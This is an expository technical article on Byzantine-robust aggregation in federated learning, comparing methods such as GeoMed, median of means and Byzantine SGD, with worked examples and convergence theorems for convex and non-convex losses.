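# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning: which methods work for convex and non-convex losses, and how they compare

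## Federated training, hostile clients and the two kinds of loss

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind mobile phones, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private or too large to copy to a data centre. Each device, or *client*, uses its own data to compute an update to the model and sends only that update to a central *server*. The server combines the updates into a better model and sends it out again.

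Because the data stays on the devices, the server has no direct way to check an update. A client with a hardware fault, or one that an attacker controls, can send anything. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which combine updates so that a few bad ones do little harm. They usually prove a guarantee for each defence under assumptions about the *loss*, the function that measures how badly the model fits the data. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) lists three defences as working for convex losses only and five as working for non-convex losses too. A "convex only" label may mean that the method fails on non-convex losses, which would rule it out for most of modern machine learning because neural networks have such losses. It may also mean only that the first paper about the method proved nothing beyond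 the convex case.

### One training round

Let n be the number of clients and d the number of parameters in the model, so that the model is a vector $w$ of d numbers. Client i has a loss $F_i(w)$, the average error of the model over the examples on that client. At the start of round t the server broadcasts the current model $w_t$. Client i computes the gradient $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$, a vector of d slopes that points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and sends it back. The server then applies an *aggregation rule* R, a function that turns the n vectors into one, and takes a step downhill:

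$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, R(g_1,\dots,g_n)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In the original scheme, R is a mean that gives more weight to clients with more data. Averaging is still the most widely deployed rule, according to *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), a paper on a blockchain-based defence.

Each client usually estimates its gradient from a small random sample of its data, called a *mini-batch*. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Clients can also return models instead of gradients. If every client takes one step and sends back $w_t - \eta g_i$, the mean of these models is exactly the model that the server would have reached from the mean gradient. McMahan and colleagues built on this identity in their Federated Averaging algorithm, where each client takes many local steps before it replies. The algorithm needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds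 than ordinary synchronised gradient descent. Some later defences use *client momentum*, where each client sends a running average of its past gradients instead of the latest one, which reduces the noise.

### Honest clients that disagree

An *honest client* follows the protocol. Honest clients still send different gradients, and the size of those differences strongly affects any defence that looks for outliers.

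In the easy case, the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that all honest clients draw their examples independently from the same distribution. Each $F_i$ then equals the overall loss on average, and the honest gradients differ from one true gradient only by sampling noise, which shrinks as each client uses more data.

With *heterogeneous data* the clients have different distributions, and their true gradients differ however much data they use. McMahan and colleagues regard this as the normal condition of federated learning, since the data on a phone reflects the habits of one user. A standard way to measure it appears in Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let H be the set of honest clients and $F_H$ the average of their losses. Heterogeneity is bounded by G if, for every model $w$,

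$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2\le G^2$$

The average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most G². A large G makes attackers harder to detect, because an honest client with unusual data can look just like a hostile one.

### The Byzantine client

The standard model of a bad client is much older than federated learning. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1982 puzzle about generals of the Byzantine army. The generals have surrounded a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, but some of them are traitors. The loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two thirds of the group.

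In federated learning, a *Byzantine client* may send any vector. It may also know the aggregation rule and every vector that the other clients send, and it may collude with other Byzantine clients (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*). Of the n clients, f are Byzantine, and the server does not know which ones. Many methods need an upper bound on f as an input, though the bound may be crude.

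*Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (2023) assumes that Byzantine clients cannot corrupt other clients, forge their messages or block communication between an honest client and the server. Staying silent achieves little in Blanchard and colleagues' model, because the server treats a missing message as a vector of zeros. Their model also assumes that the server is reliable, whereas the Byzantine generals had no trusted headquarters.

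The assumption of full knowledge is too strong for most real attacks, since a hijacked phone does not normally see the updates from other phones. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) repeats the usual defence, that a method that withstands an all-knowing attacker also withstands a less informed one. However, a method that fails against an all-knowing attacker may still be good enough in practice.

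Hostile clients also change the goal of training. Because f of the n clients can lie about their data or withhold it, the goal is to minimise $F_H$, the average loss of the honest clients, rather than the average over all n. Allouah and colleagues note that even this is impossible once f is at least n/2, because when half the clients contradict the other half, the server cannot tell from the messages alone which half is honest. The fraction f/n at which useful guarantees become impossible is the *breakdown point*, which may be below one half for a particular method.

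### Why the mean fails

In an example with a two-parameter model, six honest clients send the gradients (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2), (1.1, 2.1), (0.9, 1.9) and (1.0, 2.3). Their mean is (1.0, 2.05), and the average squared distance from it is about 0.046, so their gradients agree rather well. A seventh client, which is Byzantine, then sends (-20, -41).

The mean of all seven vectors is (-2.0, -4.1), which is -2 times the honest mean, so the server steps twice as far in the opposite direction. If the honest mean, (1.0, 2.05), is the true gradient and $\eta$ is small, the correct step would have lowered the loss by about 5.2$\eta$, which is $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient. The actual step raises the loss by about 10.4$\eta$.

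The attacker did not need luck to find that vector. To make the mean equal to any target $u$, a single Byzantine client sends

$$n\,u-\sum_{i\in H} g_i$$

Here the client sends 7 × (-2.0, -4.1) minus the honest sum (6.0, 12.3), which is (-20, -41). Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server uses any fixed weighted sum of the vectors, with no weight equal to zero, one Byzantine client can make the output anything it likes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, point out a simpler attack in which the client sends minus the sum of the other gradients, in this case (-6.0, -12.3), so that the mean is zero and the model stops moving. A client can also send infinite values and ruin the model in one round.

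A server that discards very long vectors might catch this attack, but it can miss subtler ones. The vector (-20, -41) is twenty times as long as the honest mean, and Yang and colleagues observe that the attack requires longer, and so more conspicuous, vectors as n grows. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested an attack that doesn't require such long vectors. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among 40 clients. On two of the clients (5%), they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9. These two clients computed their gradients correctly from the false labels, and the gradients had moderate values. Even so, the test accuracy of a logistic regression model fell from 88.0% to 76.8% when the server used the mean.

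The attack on the mean does not depend on the shape of the loss, so the mean is unsafe for both linear regression and deep networks. Convexity affects where training ends up when the server's aggregate is close to the true gradient in every round but never exact.

### Convex and non-convex losses

A loss F is *convex* if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points:

$$F(\theta w+(1-\theta)w')\le \theta F(w)+(1-\theta)F(w')\quad\text{for all } w, w' \text{ and } 0\le\theta\le 1$$

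A convex loss has no false valleys: any local minimum is a global one. It may still have a flat bottom with many minimisers, or a bottom so nearly flat that the minimiser is hard to locate. *Strong convexity* excludes this by requiring the loss to curve upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola. For some $\mu > 0$ and all $w, w'$,

$$F(w')\ge F(w)+\langle\nabla F(w),\,w'-w\rangle+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w'-w\|^2$$

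Such a loss has exactly one minimiser, $w^*$.

A loss $F$ is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes at a bounded rate, $\|\nabla F(w)-\nabla F(w')\|\le L\|w-w'\|$. Gradient steps are reliable because this bound limits how much the gradient can change over one step. Convex and non-convex losses can both be smooth, and most guarantees for either kind assume that they are.

Softmax regression is a typical convex case. For an image $x$, the model computes a linear score $w_c\cdot x$ for each class c and turns the scores into probabilities:

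$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot x}}$$

The loss is the average of $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class, and it is convex in the weights. Adding a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\rho > 0$, a common form of *regularisation*, makes it strongly convex.

A neural network passes its input through one or more hidden layers before it computes the scores, which is enough to make its loss non-convex. One reason is that swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, changes the parameter vector but not the function the network computes. A good network therefore has many equally good copies elsewhere in parameter space. The point halfway between two copies generally has a higher loss than either, which is impossible for a convex loss.

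McMahan and colleagues trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 units (199,210 parameters), on separate sets of 600 MNIST images and then averaged their parameters. Under a convex loss, the averaged network's loss could not exceed the mean of the two original losses. The averaged network performed badly when the two networks had started from different random values, but it did clearly better on the full training set than either original network when they had started from the same ones. This is encouraging for federated learning, where all clients start each round from the same model, but it was observed in particular networks and cannot be assumed in a proof.

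### Three meanings of "works"

Finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss is, in general, computationally intractable (NP-hard), so proofs for such losses show only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. A point where the gradient is exactly zero is a *stationary point*, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

Yin and colleagues illustrate these consequences by analysing the same algorithm under three assumptions about the loss. The server takes the median of the clients' values separately for each parameter. The data is i.i.d., and F is the expected loss on fresh examples, with smoothness constant L. All three guarantees hold with high probability and contain the same quantity Δ, which depends on the share of Byzantine clients, the amount of data and the spread of the gradients, but not on the number of rounds.

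If F is strongly convex, the guarantee concerns the *distance to the minimiser*. After T rounds,

$$\|w_T-w^*\|\le\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L+\mu}\Big)^T\|w_0-w^*\|+\frac{2}{\mu}\Delta$$

The left-hand term of the sum shrinks quickly toward zero as T grows, leaving the other term, which is an example of an *error floor*, the error that more training rounds do not remove.

If F is convex but not strongly convex, the guarantee bounds the *gap in loss*. After about $L\|w_0-w^*\|/\Delta$ rounds, $F(w_T)-F(w^*)$ is at most roughly $16\|w_0-w^*\|\Delta$ when Δ is small. The loss is then close to its minimum, though the parameters may be far from $w^*$. For example, if $F(w)=w^4$, the point w = 0.1 is 0.1 away from the minimiser, but its loss is only 0.0001 above the minimum.

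If F is non-convex but smooth, the guarantee bounds only the size of the gradient. After about $2L(F(w_0)-F(w^*))/\Delta^2$ rounds, at least one of the models produced along the way has a gradient with norm at most $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta$. That model may not be near a minimum. For example, the loss $F(w)=(w^2-1)^2$ has its minima at w = 1 and w = -1, but its gradient is also zero at w = 0, a local maximum, so a model there would meet the criterion. To choose which model to keep, the algorithm that Allouah and colleagues analyse has the server return the one at which the aggregated vector was shortest.

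For a strongly convex loss, the differences mostly disappear because $\|\nabla F(w)\|\ge\mu\|w-w^*\|$, so a small gradient means the model is close to the minimiser. A proof for smooth losses in general also covers smooth convex losses, since it does not require the loss to be non-convex. A proof that assumes convexity does not cover non-convex losses, but it does not show that the method fails on them either.

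### The comparison of 2019

Dong and colleagues compare eight methods. GeoMed uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. Krum picks the client vector closest to its nearest neighbours, and Bulyan uses Krum to select a subset of vectors before combining them. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, as a list of n numbers. DRACO gives the same data to several clients and uses an error-correcting code to recover the correct gradient. RSA (BRSA in their paper) lets each client keep its own model and penalises differences between that model and the server's. Byzantine SGD keeps a record of each client over many rounds and excludes clients whose records look wrong.

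This is their table in full, in the order they give:

| Method | Loss | Share of Byzantine clients | Data redundancy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Convex, non-convex | < 50% | No | Medium |
| GeoMed | Convex | < 50% | No | High |
| Trimmed mean | Convex, non-convex | < 50% | No | Low to medium |
| Median | Convex, non-convex | < 50% | No | Low to medium |
| RSA (BRSA) | Convex | N/A | No | Low |
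| Bulyan | Convex, non-convex | < 25% | No | Medium to high |
| DRACO | Convex, non-convex | N/A | Yes | Low |
| Byzantine SGD | Convex | < 50% | No | Low |

Dong and colleagues call their comparison coarse-grained. The ratings in the complexity column cover only the server's work in computing the aggregate, and they are given in words, with no formulas or running times to support them.

"No fixed percentage" would be a fairer entry than "N/A" for RSA and DRACO, because "N/A" does not mean that they survive any number of attackers. Dong and colleagues write that neither method limits the fraction of Byzantine clients, but they also report that DRACO works only while there are fewer Byzantine clients than half the average number of gradients computed per data sample. Li and colleagues prove an error bound for RSA that depends on the number of Byzantine clients.

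The labels in the loss column are not equally well supported. The entries for median and trimmed mean have solid backing, because Yin and colleagues proved separate theorems for strongly convex, convex and non-convex losses. For Bulyan, Dong and colleagues argue only that it adds some linear operations to Krum and must therefore converge for both kinds of loss. Their own experiment used regularised softmax regression, which has a convex loss, so it doesn't test the non-convex case. The table in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) classifies the methods differently, with Krum under non-convex losses only and RSA under strongly convex ones. Zuo and colleagues also prove that their own method converges on non-convex losses, and it aggregates with the geometric median, which Dong and colleagues list as convex only.

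## GeoMed: the geometric median

The *geometric median* of the vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$ is the point with the smallest total distance to them:

$$\mathrm{med}(g_1,\dots,g_n)=\arg\min_y\sum_{i=1}^n\|y-g_i\|$$

GeoMed uses the geometric median, the point y that minimises the sum of distances to the clients' vectors, as the aggregation rule R. The mean instead minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so each vector pulls on y with a force proportional to its distance, and a client gains influence by sending a longer vector. With plain distances, every vector pulls with a force of 1, and the geometric median is the point where the pulls balance. For a model with one parameter, it is the ordinary median. It is unique unless all the vectors lie on one line, and it need not equal any of them.

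In the seven-client example, where the Byzantine vector (-20, -41) moves the mean to (-2.0, -4.1), the geometric median is exactly (1.0, 2.0), the first honest client's vector. The unit vectors from (1.0, 2.0) toward (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2), (1.1, 2.1) and (0.9, 1.9) cancel in pairs. The unit vector toward (1.0, 2.3) is (0, 1), and the one toward the Byzantine vector is about (-0.44, -0.90), so the sum of all six has length about 0.45. Moving a distance s away from (1.0, 2.0) therefore reduces the total distance to the other six vectors by at most about 0.45s, but adds s to the distance from the first client's vector. Any move increases the total distance, so (1.0, 2.0) is the minimiser. By the same argument, any data point is a geometric median if the unit vectors from it toward the other data points have a sum of length at most 1.

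A longer hostile vector achieves little. If the seventh client sends (1, 1,000,000) instead, the geometric median moves only to about (1.01, 2.08).

The sum of distances is a convex function of y, so any local minimum the server finds is also a global minimum. The sum is convex whether or not the training loss is, so the server can compute the geometric median of gradients from a neural network as well as from a linear regression.

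### How far a minority can move it

The convergence proof for convex losses comes from Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, and it rests on a short lemma. Suppose that of m points, at least (1 − α)m lie in a ball of radius r, where α is less than one half. Then the geometric median lies within $C_\alpha r$ of the ball's centre, where

$$C_\alpha=\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}$$

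Here α is the fraction of points that may lie outside the ball, anywhere at all. To see why the lemma holds, put the centre at the origin, and let S be the set of points inside the ball and z the geometric median. The triangle inequality gives $\|z-z_i\|\ge\|z\|-2r+\|z_i\|$ for each point inside and $\|z-z_i\|\ge\|z_i\|-\|z\|$ for each point outside. Adding these up gives

$$\sum_i\|z-z_i\|\ge\sum_i\|z_i\|+(2|S|-m)\|z\|-2|S|r$$

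The left-hand side is at most $\sum_i\|z_i\|$, the total distance from the origin to the points, because z minimises the total distance to them. Hence $\|z\|\le 2|S|r/(2|S|-m)$, which is at most $C_\alpha r$. The larger the majority of points inside the ball, the smaller this bound on the median's distance from the origin.

| Fraction outside the ball, α | Constant $C_\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.25 |
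| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 11 |
| 0.49 | 51 |

The constant grows without limit as α approaches one half, so a method that in principle tolerates "less than 50%" Byzantine clients can have a very weak guarantee at 49%. The bound can also be loose at lower fractions. In the example, all six honest vectors lie within 0.32 of their mean and α = 1/7 gives a constant of 2.4, so the lemma guarantees a distance of at most 0.77, while the actual distance is 0.05.

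### Weiszfeld's iteration

No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. The classical method, which Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937, repeatedly takes a weighted average in which nearer vectors count for more:

$$y_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i g_i/\|y-g_i\|}{\sum_i 1/\|y-g_i\|}$$

The iteration starts at the mean of the seven vectors, (-2.0, -4.1), and its first three steps give about (0.43, 0.88), (0.90, 1.84) and (0.95, 1.95). The Byzantine client has 14% of the total weight in the mean, 2.7% in the first step and under 0.5% in the second.

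The formula fails when y lands on a data point, because the distance to that point is zero. Weiszfeld's method then stays there, even if the point is not the median. According to *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019), H. W. Kuhn proved in 1973 that the method converges as long as this never happens. Landing very close to a data point also causes numerical problems, because the formula then divides by a tiny number. In the example, y cannot approach the median without this happening, because the median is itself a data point. Pillutla and colleagues replace every distance below a small constant ν with ν, which rounds off the sharp tip of each distance function. They prove that this version converges to within ν/2 of the smallest average distance. In their experiments, three to five steps gave a good approximation.

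If the server computes an approximate median whose total distance is up to (1 + γ) times the minimum, the lemma of Chen and colleagues gains an error term proportional to γ times the length of the longest vector. A Byzantine client could make that term arbitrarily large. Chen and colleagues therefore have the server first discard vectors longer than a threshold of order d, and they set γ to 1/N, where N is the total number of training examples across all clients.

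### Median of means

Chen and colleagues do not apply the geometric median to the clients' gradients directly. They average within small groups first, a technique that statisticians call *median of means*. Before training, the server splits the n clients into k batches of n/k clients each. In every round, each honest client sends the gradient over all of its N/n examples, and the server then does three things:

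1. It averages the gradients within each batch.
2. It takes the geometric median of the k batch means.
3. It moves the model one step against that vector.

With k = 1 batch, GeoMed is ordinary averaging, and with k = n batches it is the plain geometric median. A Byzantine client can ruin only the mean of its own batch, so f of them can ruin at most f batch means. The other batch means are more accurate than single gradients because each one averages over N/k examples, which matters when each client holds little data. The set of Byzantine clients may change from round to round, as long as there are never more than f of them.

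### The theorem of 2017

Chen and colleagues assume that the data are i.i.d. and that the expected loss F is strongly convex with constant μ and smooth with constant L. They also assume that extreme gradients are rare enough for averages to settle quickly. The number of batches must satisfy

$$2(1+\varepsilon)f\le k\le n$$

for some fixed ε > 0, so that Byzantine clients can reach fewer than half of the batches. With step size $\eta=\mu/(2L^2)$ and enough data, the model after t rounds satisfies, with high probability,

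$$\|w_t-w^*\|\le\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}\Big)^t\|w_0-w^*\|+c\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}}$$

where c is a constant that does not depend on d, k or N. The first term shrinks by the same factor every round. For a linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated features, where μ = L = 1, the factor is 0.933, so the first term halves about every ten rounds. The second term is the error floor. Since it falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, a number of rounds proportional to log N is enough to bring the first term down to the same size.

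If the server chooses the smallest k the condition allows, k is proportional to f and the error floor is of order $\sqrt{df/N}$. The best possible error without Byzantine clients is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, so 25 Byzantine clients make the guaranteed error about five times larger, ignoring constants.

The "enough data" condition is demanding because each batch must hold more examples than the model has parameters, by at least a logarithmic factor. McMahan and colleagues' small digit-recognition network has more than three times as many parameters as MNIST has training images, so the theorem would not apply to it even if its loss were strongly convex. Chen and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper gives no evidence of how the method behaves when these conditions don't hold.

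### Where strong convexity enters

The proof first shows that the aggregate is always close to the true gradient. Fresh randomness in each round would make this easy, but the honest clients reuse the same data throughout, and an attacker who knows that data could steer the model toward parameters at which the honest gradients happen to be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues therefore prove that, with high probability, enough batches have accurate gradients at *every* possible w simultaneously. Specifically, at least (1 − α)k + f batches would be accurate if all clients were honest. The attackers can spoil f of these, which leaves (1 − α)k, and the lemma then gives

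$$\|R-\nabla F(w)\|\le\xi_1+\xi_2\|w-w^*\|$$

where R is the aggregate and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are small if each batch has plenty of data. Nothing up to this point uses strong convexity.

The proof then follows the distance to the minimiser. A step along the exact gradient changes the squared distance to

$$\|w-w^*\|^2-2\eta\langle w-w^*,\nabla F(w)\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla F(w)\|^2$$

Smoothness limits the last term to $\eta^2L^2\|w-w^*\|^2$. Strong convexity makes the inner product at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2$, so the gradient always points sufficiently away from $w^*$. With the chosen η, the exact step multiplies the distance by at most $\sqrt{1-\mu^2/(4L^2)}$, which is less than 1. Adding the aggregation error gives

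$$\|w_t-w^*\|\le\Big(\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}+\eta\xi_2\Big)\|w_{t-1}-w^*\|+\eta\xi_1$$

If the factor in brackets, q, is below 1, each round shrinks the errors left over from earlier rounds, and the errors add up to at most $\eta\xi_1/(1-q)$ however long training lasts.

For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, the exact step may leave the distance unchanged, so this inequality no longer rules out accumulating errors. For a non-convex loss, the exact step can increase the distance. For example, with $F(w)=(w^2-1)^2$, a small step from $w=-0.5$ moves toward the minimum at -1 and away from the one at 1. The argument fails in both cases, but the geometric median can still be close to the true gradient, which is what a proof for non-convex losses requires.

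### Choosing the number of batches

Using fewer batches puts more examples in each, which makes the batch means more accurate but lets a given number of attackers spoil a larger share of them. In the theorem's more detailed form, the error floor is proportional to $C_\alpha\sqrt k$, and α must be larger than f/k. If 5 of 100 clients are Byzantine and α is taken at its lower limit, $C_\alpha\sqrt k$ is about 21.1 with 100 batches of one client and about 13.4 with 20 batches of five. With 10 batches, the attackers could spoil half of them, and the guarantee no longer holds. The server needs a reasonable upper bound on f to choose the number of batches, because underestimating f loses the protection and overestimating it reduces accuracy.

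Larger batches have another benefit, which has nothing to do with attackers. When gradients are skewed, their geometric median differs from their mean even if every client is honest, and averaging first reduces the skew. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, split the error of median of means into this bias, which depends on the size of the batches, and a random error, which depends on their number. For several broad classes of distributions, they prove a total error of order

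$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\|\Sigma\|\,k}{N}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of one sample, tr Σ its total variance and ‖Σ‖ its largest variance in any one direction. If the variance is 1 in each of d directions, this is $\sqrt{d/N}+\sqrt{k/N}$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{dk/N}$ when d and k are both large. Their samples contain no hostile values, so the result does not remove the factor $\sqrt f$ from the 2017 theorem. It does make it more plausible that the price of extra batches is partly an artefact of the proof, a possibility that Chen and colleagues raise themselves.

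### Later uses in federated learning

Heterogeneous data make the geometric median less accurate because the honest gradients no longer lie close together. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data*, bound the expected squared distance between the geometric median and the honest mean by $C_\alpha^2$ times the sum of two variances, with α = f/n. The first is the noise in each honest client's mini-batch gradient, and the second is the variation between the clients' true gradients, which is at most G². With a quarter of the clients Byzantine, $C_\alpha^2$ is 9. Their method reduces the noise by having each client correct its gradient with stored earlier ones. To reduce the variation between clients, the server replaces the n messages with n averages of s randomly drawn messages, using no message more than s times.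 The honest averages differ less, but up to sf of the averages may contain a Byzantine message. Their proof assumes strong convexity, although their experiments include non-convex losses.

Pillutla and colleagues adapted the geometric median to *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only a weighted average of the clients' vectors. Most robust rules need to inspect the vectors separately, but Weiszfeld's iteration does not, because each step is a weighted average. In Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), their method, each client trains a model $w_i$ for several local steps. The server broadcasts a trial point $z$, and each client computes its own weight, which is its share of the data divided by $\max(\nu,\|z-w_i\|)$. The protocol returns the weighted average of the models, which becomes the next trial point. RFA does this three times per round, so it needs three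 times the communication of ordinary averaging. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a defence based on the signs of the gradients, also uses three steps when it runs RFA. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) offers a smoothed geometric median as one way to combine models when each client keeps a personalised version.

RFA assumes a weaker attacker than the other methods here. A corrupted client may submit any model, but it must then take part honestly in the averaging. A client that lied about its weight could dominate the result. Pillutla and colleagues exclude such fully Byzantine clients because no rule built only from secure averages can withstand them. Their convergence theorem covers i.i.d. data, a strongly convex least-squares loss and corruption of fewer than half of the clients. The theorem also requires many clients per round. With a quarter of the clients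 corrupted, about 700 per round are enough for the guarantee to cover 3.3 million rounds with 99% probability. Pillutla and colleagues also used RFA to train a convolutional network on handwritten characters and a recurrent network on Shakespeare's plays, both of which have non-convex losses.

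## Byzantine SGD: excluding clients by their record over many rounds

The geometric median compares the clients' vectors within a single round. A Byzantine client can exploit this by adding a small, constant error to its gradients, which looks like ordinary mini-batch noise in any one round. After t rounds, the sum of an honest client's noise has a length of order √t, because most of it cancels, while the sum of constant errors grows in proportion to t. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) uses this difference to defend stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is training with mini-batch gradients. The server keeps a record of every client, permanently excludes those whose record strays too far from the others, and averages the gradients from the rest.

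### The algorithm

The server needs to know a bound V on the distance between an honest client's gradient and the true gradient, and a bound D on the distance from the starting model $w_0$ to a minimiser $w^*$. It also fixes the number of rounds T and an acceptable probability of failure δ. From these it computes two thresholds:

$$\tau_B=4V\sqrt{T\ln(16nT/\delta)},\qquad \tau_A=D\,\tau_B$$

All n clients start out as accepted. In each round t, the server does the following:

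1. It broadcasts $w_t$ and receives a vector $g_{t,i}$ from each client i.
2. It adds $g_{t,i}$ to a running sum $B_i$, and adds the inner product $\langle g_{t,i},\,w_t-w_0\rangle$ to a running sum $A_i$.
3. It computes $A_{\rm med}$, the ordinary median of the numbers $A_i$.
4. It finds a client whose $B_i$ lies within $\tau_B$ of the sums of more than half of all clients, and takes that $B_i$ as $B_{\rm med}$.
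5. It chooses $g_{\rm med}$ from the current gradients in the same way, with 2V as the distance.
6. It excludes every client whose $A_i$ is more than $\tau_A$ from $A_{\rm med}$, whose $B_i$ is more than $\tau_B$ from $B_{\rm med}$, or whose current gradient is more than 4V from $g_{\rm med}$.
7. It adds up the gradients of the accepted clients, divides by n, and takes a step of η times the result downhill. If the new model is further than D from $w_0$, the server moves it back to the nearest point within that distance.

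The output is the average of the models from all T rounds. Steps 4 and 5 take little computation because every honest client is very likely to qualify. The server can check clients at random until one qualifies, which Alistarh and colleagues show takes at most two guesses on average.

### Ten clients over 10,000 rounds

For n = 10, V = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 18.9, so $\tau_B$ is about 1,739. An honest client's noise typically adds up to a length of 100 or less over the whole run, far below this threshold. With at least 99% probability, the server never excludes an honest client.

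Suppose a Byzantine client adds the same error of length 1 to every gradient. The check on the current gradient allows a distance of 4, so it does not catch this client. However, the client's sum $B_i$ drifts away from the honest ones by 1 per round and crosses the threshold after roughly 1,739 rounds. An error of length 0.5 takes about twice as long to catch. With an error below about 0.17, the sum stays under the threshold for all 10,000 rounds, so the server never catches the client. These figures assume that $B_{\rm med}$ equals the sum of the true gradients. In the worst case the proof allows, $B_{\rm med}$ is itself off, and a client can add an average error of up to 0.43 without being caught.

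In effect, each client has a budget for its total error, which it can spend quickly on large errors or slowly on small ones.

The sum $B_i$ does not detect errors that keep changing direction. For example, if a model with one parameter swings back and forth around the minimiser, a Byzantine client can always push it outward. The client's errors have opposite signs on the two sides, so they cancel in $B_i$. $A_i$ multiplies each error by the model's distance from its starting point, which is greater on the far side of the minimiser than on the near side, so the errors do not cancel in $A_i$.

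### Why the remaining errors do little harm

Write $e_{t,i}=g_{t,i}-\nabla F(w_t)$ for a client's error in round t. In the proof, the harm it does is the inner product of $e_{t,i}$ with $w_t-w^*$. The server cannot compute this because it doesn't know the minimiser, but the inner product splits into two parts:

$$\langle e_{t,i},\,w_t-w^*\rangle=\langle e_{t,i},\,w_t-w_0\rangle+\langle e_{t,i},\,w_0-w^*\rangle$$

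The part with $w_t-w_0$, summed over the rounds, is the client's deviation in A. In the other part, $w_0-w^*$ is the same in every round, so the sum is at most D times the client's deviation in B. Limiting both deviations therefore limits the total harm.

Alistarh and colleagues show that one Byzantine client contributes at most $16DV\sqrt{T\ln(16nT/\delta)}$ while the server still accepts it. The average harm from f such clients, per client and round, is then at most

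$$16\,\frac fn\,DV\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16nT/\delta)}{T}}$$

which goes to zero as T grows. With a million rounds instead of 10,000, the largest constant error that escapes detection in the example falls from 0.17 to about 0.019. The bound also covers clients that the server excludes later, since they passed every check until then. The server can therefore carry on after an exclusion without restarting the training.

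### How many rounds it takes

For a convex, L-smooth loss, the average model $\bar w$ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and the best step size,

$$F(\bar w)-F(w^*)\le O\left(\frac{LD^2}{T}+\frac{DV\sqrt{C}}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac fn\cdot\frac{DV\sqrt{C}}{\sqrt T}\right),\qquad C=\ln(16nT/\delta)$$

If L, D and V are constants, the gap in loss falls below ε after

$$\tilde O\left(\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2n}+\frac{(f/n)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

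rounds, where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Ordinary SGD with only honest clients needs $1/\varepsilon+1/(\varepsilon^2n)$, so Byzantine clients add $(f/n)^2/\varepsilon^2$. This is less than $1/(\varepsilon^2n)$ as long as f is below √n. With 100 clients, nine Byzantine ones therefore less than double the number of rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, while 30 can multiply it by up to ten.

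This theorem has no error floor, unlike the theorem of Chen and colleagues for GeoMed, because honest clients draw a fresh example in every round instead of reusing a fixed dataset. The number of parameters d doesn't appear in the theorem either, but it can still matter through V, because the length of the noise vector grows as √d if the noise in each parameter has a fixed size.

The constants in the bound are large. In the example with four Byzantine clients and D = L = 1, the full bound on the gap is about 0.76 after 10,000 rounds. If the gradient is zero at the minimiser, this is weaker than the limit of 0.5 that smoothness already places on the gap at the start. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 700,000 rounds.

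For a strongly convex loss, the server runs the algorithm repeatedly. Each run halves the bound D on the distance to the minimiser, and the total number of rounds is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac1\mu+\frac{1}{\mu\varepsilon n}+\frac{(f/n)^2}{\mu\varepsilon}\right)$$

### A matching lower bound

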